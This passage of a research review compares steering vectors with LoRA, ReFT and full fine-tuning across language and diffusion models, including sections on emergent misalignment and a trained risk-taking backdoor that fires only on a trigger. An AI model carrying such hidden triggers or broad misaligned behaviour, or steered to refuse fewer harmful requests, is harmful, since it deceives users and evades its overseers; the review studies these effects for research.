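Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much of a trained direction's effect comes from the network. Their yardstick is the effect of copying the whole activation from one run into another, which involves no training and transfers everything the model computed at that point. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order, copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and copying only the part along a unit vector d changes it by

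(w·d)(Δ·d).

These effects add up to w·Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the remaining directions together move the output in the opposite direction. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the total effect is 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w contributes 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it contributes −0.21. The extra 0.21 comes from moving the activation along the second axis, where the two runs don't differ.

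Training with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect will find such directions. In fourteen models, directions trained just before the output with the usual cross-entropy loss typically moved the answer 1.6 to 3.0 times as far as copying the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, the typical error was about 3%. Deeper inside six small models, the cross-entropy directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places they moved the output, mostly by small amounts, even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. The difference in means came much closer to the whole activation's effect than the cross-entropy directions did, with a total effect 0.88 times as large when one task is excluded.

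These experiments copied activations between runs instead of adding steering vectors, and Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers do not apply to steering. The incentive probably does apply, since a trained steering vector also comes from a loss that rewards its effect on the output. Copying the whole activation shows how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but it does not settle the debate about illusions.

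### Vectors that push the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* confirms earlier findings that steering with computed vectors often works on average, but that its effect varies widely between prompts and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended. Suppose a caution vector raises the probability of the safe choice by 0.3 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other 40. The average increase is 0.14. But fine-tuning will train the model to be cautious on all 100 prompts, so on those 40 it will have to do something other than add the same vector.

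Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace the wrong-way pushes to curvature. They took a loss that is low when the model begins its answer in the desired way, and computed its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. The main term in the resulting matrix is

α²JᵀSJ,

averaged over prompts. J is the Jacobian again, and S depends on the next-token probabilities. The directions with the largest curvature, which they call sharp, are roughly those that the later layers amplify most, and the amplification varies from prompt to prompt. The correction is to subtract the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions.

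Those components made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but removing them had a large effect. The researchers steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored the generated text for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The corrected vector beat the difference in means in all 25 conditions. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 78% of harmful requests. The uncorrected vector was meant to strengthen refusal but lowered that rate to 36% to 44%, depending on the layer. The corrected vector raised it to 88% to 98%.

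At layer 10 of Qwen, the original vector produced a refusal rate of 44% and the corrected one 98%, although their cosine was about 0.98. So a high cosine does not guarantee the same behavior, and a low one does not rule it out. This is compatible with the finding that random additions hardly change a trait. A random vector in Qwen's activation space has only about 0.4% of its squared length along any 15 directions, so adding one will rarely move the activations far along the sharp directions.

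Azizi and colleagues suggest, based on the geometry, that sharp directions pick up surface features such as wording and response format, which can accompany the opposite of the intended behavior. A simpler problem is that at least part of the effect must be general disruption. At this dose, pushing in either direction made Qwen refuse less than it did without steering, with 68% refusals when the layer 10 vector was reversed.

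The most striking result, "anti-steer" rates of 53% to 100% from steering along the sharp part alone, is less convincing. A prompt counted as anti-steered whenever the target token, such as "Great", was less likely than an opposing one, even if this was already true before steering. Random vectors gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions.

### A standard for success

A team that wants to use steering to forecast fine-tuning needs a stricter test than a few convincing outputs. It should first compare its caution vector with no steering and with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and strength. A vector that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones. If the team tried many layers and kept the best result, it should do the same for each random vector. Random vectors are fairly easy to beat, because activations hardly vary in most directions.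 A harder control is to shuffle the "cautious" and "risky" labels, recompute the difference in means and rescale it to the same length as the caution vector.

The team should plot the behavior against several positive and negative values of α, including zero, because a single dose can mislead. Over some range, caution should rise with α and fall when the sign flips. Without steering, for example, Qwen wrongly refused 4% of a set of harmless prompts. Azizi and colleagues found that steering with the difference in means raised this to 16% at a dose of 1, and at a dose of 2 the model fully refused 53% of them. Yet at a dose of 5 it refused fewer harmful requests than the unsteered model did. The prompts and scoring differed between these tests, but a team that tried only one dose could have concluded either that steering increased refusal or that it reduced it.

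The 53% also shows that measuring the behavior alone is not enough, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. To check a model steered toward caution, the team could add choices with an obvious answer, such as a sure $2,000 or a sure $3,000. A model that prefers the $2,000 is no longer making sensible choices, whatever its attitude to risk. For free text, someone has to check that the answers are coherent and that the scoring works. On unsteered Mistral-7B, a method based mainly on keywords found 12% refusals, while a language model judge found 52%.

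The team should build the vector on one set of prompts, choose the layer and steering strength on a second, and test it on a third set with different wording. Wu and colleagues criticized an experiment on factual recall that trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, because many directions can pass such a test. The team should report both the average effect and the share of prompts on which the vector shifted behavior the wrong way.

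Finally, the team should report computed and trained vectors separately. Keeping the best of many computed vectors falls somewhere in between, because it selects for an effect on the output, as training does. The two results together are more informative than either one:

| Computed vector | Trained vector | What to conclude about the model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Activations already differ along a direction that can drive the behavior. |
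| Fails | Works | Later layers can produce the behavior, perhaps by a route the model does not normally use. |
| Works | Fails | The training of the vector probably went wrong, since it could have found the computed one. |
| Fails | Fails | Steering gives no reason to expect reweighting. |

The psychopathy test by Xu and colleagues belongs in the second row because only the trained vector changed the score much. A trained vector is weaker evidence about the model's own mechanism than a computed one, because gradient descent can use any route that lowers the loss, including one that is inactive on every ordinary prompt. A computed vector can only capture differences the model already shows between cautious and risky prompts, though some of these may be unrelated to its choices. Adding enough of either kind of vector can also push activations along that direction outside their normal range.

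When only the trained vector works, the team can use Tanyel and Ayvaz's benchmark, which copies the whole activation from a cautious run into a risky one at the same layer. If this makes the model more cautious, the layer carries something relevant that the difference in means missed. If it has no effect, the trained vector probably works through a mechanism that the model itself doesn't use.

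## Steering, ReFT and LoRA trained for the same task

A steering test examines only the model before fine-tuning. Researchers can make a more direct comparison by training a steering vector, an edit to the activations (ReFT) and a weight update (LoRA) on the same data and objective, then measuring how well each performs. If the vector matches fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that the two work in the same way, because scores depend heavily on how carefully researchers train each method, and different mechanisms can produce the same score.

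### LoReFT and LoRA

The main ReFT edit, LoReFT, is h → h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh). It replaces Rh, the coordinates of h in the subspace spanned by the rows of R, with the learned coordinates Mh + b. Rᵀ converts the difference into a vector that is added to h.

If R has a single row r, then M has a single row m and the edit adds r(m·h + b − r·h). With m = r, the edit adds the fixed vector br, as in ordinary steering. With m and b both zero, it is directional ablation. With m = 2r and b = 0, it doubles the component of h along r. If m points in another direction, the edit replaces the component along r with a value computed from h's component along m. Training can produce any of these edits, so a good LoReFT score is weak evidence about which one was learned.

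*ReFT* compared LoReFT with LoRA in 2024, on models that are now old:

| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, eight tests | LLaMA-7B | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Commonsense, eight tests | Llama-3 8B | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic, four tests | LLaMA-7B | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, four tests | LLaMA-13B | 51.1% | 49.6% |
| Instruction following, win rate | Llama-2 7B | 81.5% | 85.6% |

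On the commonsense tests, LoReFT trained parameters equal to about 0.03% of the model's total, and LoRA 0.7% to 0.8%. Some of LoReFT's lead comes from comparison with a weak baseline, since a LoRA variant called DoRA reached 85.2% on Llama-3 8B. LoReFT did worse than LoRA on the arithmetic tests, which required the model to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. LoReFT edits only a few positions in the prompt, and the paper suggests that the effect fades as the answer gets longer. The paper leaves open whether the edits create new causal pathways or change the strength of existing ones, which we would need to know to predict from steering what fine-tuning will do.

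### AxBench and its successors

Steering usually aims at a trait or topic rather than correct answers. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this, in which a model has to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to unrelated instructions. It uses two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B models, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. Half of these examples contain the concept.

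A language model judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a vector that produces gibberish containing the concept scores zero. For the steering methods, the best of 14 steering strengths was chosen for each concept using half the test instructions, and the methods were then scored on the other half.

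| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it when added to the model's activations. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, nearly the same as LoRA's 0.637. Three other ways of finding a direction scored between 0.098 and 0.127.

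The difference in means was among the best methods at detecting a concept, with an average AUROC of 0.942 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it steered poorly. So a direction that detects a concept accurately may still control it poorly.

The vector in the last row scored almost nothing, even though it was trained with the same kind of loss as the fine-tuning baselines. The failure came from the training procedure, not from a limit on what a vector can do, so it isn't evidence against the forecast. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* trained vectors with the same kind of loss but varied the dose at random, which made training much more stable. Averaged over the same four layers, its vectors scored 0.650 and its LoRAs 0.640.

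The same paper then replaced the loss with a preference objective. When training adds the vector, the objective favors the answer with the concept over the one without it. When training removes the vector's direction from the activations, it favors the answer without the concept. This raised the averages to 0.720 for vectors, 0.714 for LoRA and 0.770 for LoReFT. On the larger Gemma-3 models, the vectors came out well ahead of both:

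| Model | Prompting | Vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

I doubt a single vector is really better than LoRA for these models. The paper acknowledges that searching more settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT also edited only the prompt, while the answers could be up to 768 tokens long, six times the limit for the smaller models.

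Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited the sparse autoencoder result. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of directions called features. AxBench took its concepts from automatically generated descriptions of such features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features in Gemma-2-9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as AxBench's published result for LoRA, but lower than prompting.

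The comparison is loose because they did not retrain LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. They considered only concepts for which they had found a matching feature. Even so, this is better evidence for existing directions than a trained vector provides, because the autoencoder learned its features by summarizing activations the model already produces. One selection step favored features likely to affect the output, but leaving it out made little difference.

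### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Putting a bridge into every answer is a simple behavior. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* tried the comparison on mathematics, using reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made solutions with the correct final answer in a box more likely. The researchers trained either all the weights, a rank-4 LoRA, or one steering vector at the end of every layer. These are the accuracies when training and testing used the same dataset, either GSM8K or the harder MATH:

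| Model | Dataset | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 44.5% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 70.4% | 69.4% | 65.3% |
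| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 50.8% |

In seven of the eight cases, the vectors achieved 80% to 100% of full fine-tuning's gain. In the remaining case, Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, they beat full fine-tuning by seven points. The researchers attribute this to the regularizing effect of training so few parameters. But LoRA beat full fine-tuning by even more, and the researchers tried only a narrow range of training settings, so the full fine-tuning run may have gone badly.

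Gaps of about five to seven points remain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B on both datasets, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. In the paper's table, LoRA is one to three points short of full fine-tuning in seven of the eight cases, although the text says that LoRA always closes the remaining gap. With 500 test problems, a difference of one or two points means little.

The reward counts an answer only if it appears in a box, and an untuned base model is unlikely to put it there, which would explain the 0.6% and 1.1% in the table. Much of the gain of more than 75 points therefore probably comes from learning the answer format, which a constant vector seems well suited to teach, rather than from better arithmetic.

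### What the math vectors do

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up study of the vectors, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on six math benchmarks. With a vector at every layer, Qwen averaged 42.9% and Llama 25.8%, compared with 43.8% and 26.4% for full fine-tuning.

The untuned Qwen and Llama models started from 14.3% and 11.7%, with each token sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. When they always chose the most probable token, they scored 24.8% and 21.5%. That change requires no training and yields 36% of full fine-tuning's gain for Qwen and 67% for Llama. Much of the gain from both kinds of training may therefore come from making the models less random.

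Sinii and colleagues then trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer. The last layer's vector can affect only the choice of the next token, and in Qwen it raised the score to 29.4%. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they appended "To" to each prompt without changing the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. In Llama the first word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

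The vector one layer earlier did more. In Qwen, it worked mainly through the last layer's MLP and directly on the output, and hardly changed which tokens attended to which. Besides "To", it made words about method more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with symbols that begin Python comments. Vectors in the middle layers reached about 40%, but how they work is harder to trace.

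By the time the effect of a steering vector trained at an early layer reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. At the end of the network, the effects of all but the last layer's vector converged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another and about 0.21 with the last layer's. Even among steering vectors for one task, similar results came from different directions and partly different mechanisms, so a score alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

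The direction still matters at a given layer. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, each constrained to be orthogonal to the original, and neither performed as well. Steering vectors therefore seem less interchangeable for this task than for politeness or sentiment, which Venkatesh and Kurapath studied.

They also moved full sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on a base model gave its instruction-tuned version 55% to 94% of the benefit of that version's own vectors. Vectors moved from the instruction-tuned version to the base model gave only 28% to 38%. Instruction tuning evidently left much of the response to these directions in place, as claim 3 requires, but the asymmetry means something also changed.

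### A constant shift in image and video models

The best check on whether a vector and fine-tuning share a mechanism comes from image generation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied eight models that turn random noise into an image or video over a series of steps. Developers had tuned these models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for things such as spelling requested text correctly or pleasing human judges. The researchers froze the version of each model from before this tuning and trained vectors to make its output match the tuned model's, without using the reward.

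The vectors were the same for every prompt and token but varied across layers and between early and late steps. They recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in the two video models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the tuned model's LoRA. Training only the vectors with reinforcement learning produced slightly larger gains than the tuned models achieved on text rendering and human preference.

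A constant vector can help the model write a different phrase in each image because attention responds to it differently on each prompt. Suppose an image token puts a share m of its attention on the text tokens. If every text token's key moves by the same vector δ, the odds m/(1 − m) are multiplied by

exp(q·δ/√d),

where q is the image token's query and d is the size of the attention head. If this factor is 4, a share of 0.2 rises to 0.5. For an image token whose query is at right angles to δ, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. The vector is constant, but the frozen network makes its effect depend on the prompt.

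Meral and colleagues also averaged the difference between the tuned and original models' activations and used the average as a steering vector. This is close to a test of claim 2, because it uses the direction in which fine-tuning moved the activations. For human preference on Stable Diffusion, the average shift recovered 61% of the gain, or 79% when rescaled to the length of the trained vectors. For text rendering, it recovered only 21.5%, and the part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the average shift kept 96% of the full vectors' effect.

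The vectors nearly matched fine-tuning on both rewards, but only the human-preference vectors pointed in roughly the direction that fine-tuning had moved the activations on average. In the text-rendering model, the useful change may have varied from prompt to prompt and mostly averaged out.

Both methods improved text rendering mainly by changing the text representations that image tokens read. When the researchers made image tokens read the original model's text representations instead, the steered model kept 20.5% of its gain and the tuned model kept 26.4%. When they gave the tuned model the steered model's text representations, it kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 44.0% when the representations came from a model steered for human preference. The tuned model could therefore use the representations produced by steering for text rendering, which is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism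 than matching scores. These results don't show which directions carry the information.

Vectors did worse when the model had to learn something new. DreamBooth fine-tunes an image model on a few pictures of a subject so it can draw that subject. Vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. For models tuned by reinforcement learning, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors.

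### Where one vector is not enough

Preference tuning on general chat data is harder to imitate with a constant vector. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on UltraFeedback, a dataset of better and worse answers to many kinds of prompt. The adapter takes the activations at one layer of a Gemma-2 chat model as input and selects which sparse autoencoder features to strengthen or weaken for each token. On the 2B model, it cut the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58, close to the 2.19 that full fine-tuning reached. Constant vectors did not reduce the loss adequately.

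One likely reason is that no single direction distinguishes good answers from bad ones across so many prompts. Ferrao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell preferred from rejected answers using the activations at the final token. The best of the four layers they tried gave 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers had only 800 training examples. The explanation is still plausible, because a better answer may be shorter on one prompt and more detailed on another, while a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same direction on both.

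The team's caution data would be much narrower, so a constant vector is more promising for them. If they later added examples of politeness, honesty and good formatting, they could infer little about the whole training run from successful steering for caution.

### From equal scores to equal mechanisms

Ferrao and colleagues' results on their larger model, Gemma-2-9B, show that two methods can reach similar preference losses but produce models with very different abilities. The adapter reached a loss of 2.46, slightly better than the 2.74 of a publicly available, fully fine-tuned model. Yet the fully fine-tuned model solved 77.8% of GSM8K problems, while the model with the adapter solved none. The adapter also cut the model's win rate on open-ended instructions from 34.7% to 0.2%. It had lowered the loss largely by manipulating features related to style and formatting.

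In a milder example from the math experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned somewhat different things from the same problems depending on the training method. After training on GSM8K, it scored 76.5% on that dataset with full fine-tuning and 70.4% with vectors. On MATH, which was not used in training, it scored higher with vectors (22.8%) than with full fine-tuning (16.9%).

Prompting gives another reason not to infer a shared mechanism from similar scores. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.698 on AxBench and LoReFT scored 0.701, but few people would conclude that the prompt works through the subspace LoReFT learned.

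Suppose a model's caution is a + b, where a and b come from two different directions and both start at zero, and training should bring the sum to 2. A method that can change only a will set a = 2. Gradient descent on both, with equal step sizes, will reach a = 1 and b = 1. The two models score the same, but removing a's direction from the second leaves half its caution in place. So even if changing a alone works perfectly, that doesn't prove that training will leave b unchanged when it can change both.

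Parity is some evidence that fine-tuning will only reweight existing directions. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and gradient descent often takes the easiest way to lower the loss. If one vector is enough, training may well take that easy route. The early match between weight updates and trained activation edits also supports this. But the team's original vector was probably a difference in means, and AxBench and the diffusion experiments both found large gaps between computed and trained vectors.

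If a steering vector scores well below LoRA, the gap is just as hard to interpret. The vector may have been poorly trained, as on AxBench, or fine-tuning may push along the same direction but only on certain tokens, which would still be reweighting.

### Whether a vector can only amplify

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* argues from its results that the untuned models already had the reasoning skills they needed. This argument depends on a working assumption, which the experiments do not test, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. If that is true, any successful steering proves that the model already had the skill.

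In one sense, steering only uses what the network already has, because it leaves the weights of every later layer unchanged. But adding a constant to a nonlinear unit's input can change what the unit computes. For example, a unit that outputs 1 when the sum of two binary inputs is at least 2 detects that both inputs are on. If steering adds 1 to the sum, the unit then detects that at least one is on, even if nothing in the original network did so. A steering vector can also switch on a unit that stays at zero on every ordinary input, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network.

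The fictional people are a real example, since the original image model had never seen them, yet fixed vectors produced most of the gain in likeness. The vectors may only have combined noses, chins and hairstyles that the model could already draw. But if "already there" includes every possible combination of existing features, hardly any result could count against the assumption.

Checking what the untuned model can do on its own is more informative. Meral and colleagues did this with 146 prompts that ask for particular objects, colors and arrangements, on which the untuned model had failed with three random starting points. With a fourth, it succeeded on 14.9% of them, so it could already handle at least some of these prompts, but unreliably. Steering recovered 97.7% of the tuned model's gain on the same prompts.

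## Looking for the steering direction inside fine-tuned models

The steering forecast is about what happens inside a fine-tuned model, so the most direct test is to fine-tune a model and measure where its activations have moved. This movement is fairly easy to measure, but it is hard to choose a steering vector to compare it with, because many of the vectors in this research come from the fine-tuned model itself.

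### One line in the adapter's output

Wang and colleagues' caution experiment was part of a study of out-of-context reasoning, where a model combines facts from its fine-tuning data to answer questions that no single training example answers. They gave Gemma 3 12B four tasks:

- Risk: the model learned to always choose the safe option, or always the risky one, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.
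- Risk with a backdoor: it learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then had to report that it had such a trigger.
- Locations: it learned distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and real cities, and then had to name the city.
- Functions: it learned the outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name, and then had to describe the function.

They trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLPs, either in every layer or on the output matrix of a single layer. Training one layer was usually enough, though the best layer ranged from layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 to layer 22 for risk. Training every layer worked much worse on functions and locations, probably because of overfitting.

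Nearly all the additions at the 40 token positions lay along one line, which is informative because a rank-64 adapter can write along 64 directions. But Wang and colleagues took the absolute value of each cosine, so two additions that point in opposite directions also score 1. The 40 positions also came from only two passages.

To test how much of the behavior this line explains, they turned adapters into constant vectors, for example by scaling the additions to the same length and averaging them. On the function task, these vectors came close to the adapter in early layers but gave more variable results and generalized less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the LoRAs on every task except the backdoor.

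The function and location tasks also allow a comparison with a vector available before training. If "City 12345" stands for London, the obvious choice is the average activation on "London" minus the activation on "City 12345". Adding this kind of contrast vector in early layers gives good test results, so one would expect training to find the same direction.

For functions, at least, the trained vectors resembled neither the contrast vectors nor one another. Parts of the vectors that have no effect could explain the low cosine similarities, but each trained vector should then still resemble the contrast vector for its own function more than those for other functions. Wang and colleagues found no such pattern. They made this comparison only for trained vectors, not for LoRAs, and they didn't make it for risk, so it doesn't settle the caution team's case.

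For the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues trained a vector and added it to the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was there. Surprisingly, the model still took risks only when the trigger was present, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training. Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. Attention heads compare this query with the keys of earlier tokens, so they would bring back information that favors risk only when the trigger is present. In support of this, restoring the original queries in all layers made the backdoor ineffective. As in the image models, attention can make a constant vector's effect depend on the prompt. However, neither the vector nor the LoRA did well at getting the model to report its backdoor.

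### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have looked hardest for a shared direction in emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

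Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. In most of these experiments, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment.

When a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice praises dictators, nothing in the advice taught it to do so. Perhaps the model already had a direction for harmful behavior in general, and fine-tuning reweighted it by making it more active.

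In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a steering direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice with a rank-32 LoRA on every matrix, after which 18.8% of its answers were misaligned. At each layer, they then computed the difference between the tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. When they added the vector for a middle layer to the original model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

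The ablation experiments used a smaller fine-tune with nine rank-1 adapters, which gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Removing each layer's own vector reduced this to zero, and removing a single vector reduced it to 1%. Removing a vector from the same medical model also reduced misalignment in a model trained on extreme sports advice, from 20.2% to 4.5%.

The steering direction was sufficient in the original model and largely necessary in two fine-tuned ones. The steering result also counts against repurposing, because the later layers of the original model already responded to the vector. But the vector came from a model that was already misaligned, so nobody could have computed it before training.

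### What a cosine of 0.04 means

A single rank-1 LoRA can also cause emergent misalignment. Its output vector b is in effect a steering vector learned during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning works by strengthening the shared direction, b should point along it, but the cosine similarity between b and the difference in means at the same layer was only 0.04.

That is small, but higher than one would expect by chance. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about

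1/√n.

The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.014. A cosine of 0.04 is 2.9 standard deviations from zero, and two random directions would have a cosine at least that far from zero about once in 240 tries. However, only 0.16% of b's squared length lies along the other vector, because that share is the square of the cosine. Random directions are also a lenient standard, because two vectors from the same model may share features that have nothing to do with misalignment.

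Soligo and colleagues found some evidence for two explanations. One is that both vectors contain the direction that matters, plus a lot of noise. If each has a shared part of length 1, a cosine of 0.04 implies that the rest of each vector is about 4.9 long. They tested this explanation at layer 24 of a model with one adapter. Removing the difference-in-means direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, so the small overlap matters, even though removing it shortened b by less than 0.1%.

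Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76%. The rest of the stream at that point comes from layers that training left unchanged, which means much of the activity that the misaligned answers depended on did not come directly from the adapter.

The other explanation is that b and the difference in means point in different directions but have similar effects in later layers. When the researchers added each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations reached a cosine similarity of 0.42, far more than random vectors produced. Sinii and colleagues' math vectors converged in a similar way. A team that compared the two vectors only at layer 24 might conclude that fine-tuning had replaced the steering direction, and would miss the partial agreement in later layers.

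### Directions that do not transfer

Soligo and colleagues described their direction as convergent because fine-tunes on different datasets produced similar vectors, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Those datasets all consisted of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a wider range of datasets, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content.

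| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

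The format of the training data seems to matter as much as its content. The direction learned from bad medical advice was more similar to the one learned from text expressing a taste for recorder solos than to the one learned from the same advice written as code. Some of what looked like a general misalignment direction may therefore reflect ordinary chat style.

Low cosines alone would not settle the question, as the 0.04 case shows, but Li and colleagues also tried an ablation. Their Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

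An ablation can backfire like this because it removes a component whether it points toward misalignment or away from it. If the medical model's activations lay on the aligned side of the insecure-code direction, the ablation would remove something that was reducing misalignment. The result comes from one model and one layer, and comparing it with ablations of random directions would make it more convincing. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every misaligned fine-tune relies on a single direction.

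Fine-tunes might share components even when their directions differ. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a tuned model into the original, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the activations at layer 23 toward the tuned model's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads they tested ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

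They then replaced the outputs of each tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared this with replacing random heads in the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one tuned model into another restored an average of 59% to 119% of their effect on the model's preference between two fixed answers.

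This is good evidence that the three fine-tunes changed some of the same components, although the generation test used only nine prompts. The researchers computed all three directions from answers written by the medical model, which may have made the fine-tunes look more alike. The experiment also doesn't show what these heads did before fine-tuning. Training may have changed their outputs by altering their own weights or their inputs from earlier layers, so the result fits reweighting and repurposing about equally well.

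The training method can matter even when the model and data stay the same. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully tuned models 0.3%. The cosine between the activation shift and their misalignment direction was 0.17 for a rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. In a second, independent set of measurements, every fine-tune of the instruct model moved against the direction, but full fine-tuning still moved furthest, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the signs of the cosines.

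The direction also worked as a steering vector. Adding it to a model that shared only pretraining with its source produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was modest, but someone applying the forecast would count it as successful steering and expect both kinds of fine-tuning to strengthen the direction. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did not strengthen it in this experiment, although full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment.

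### Vectors taken after training

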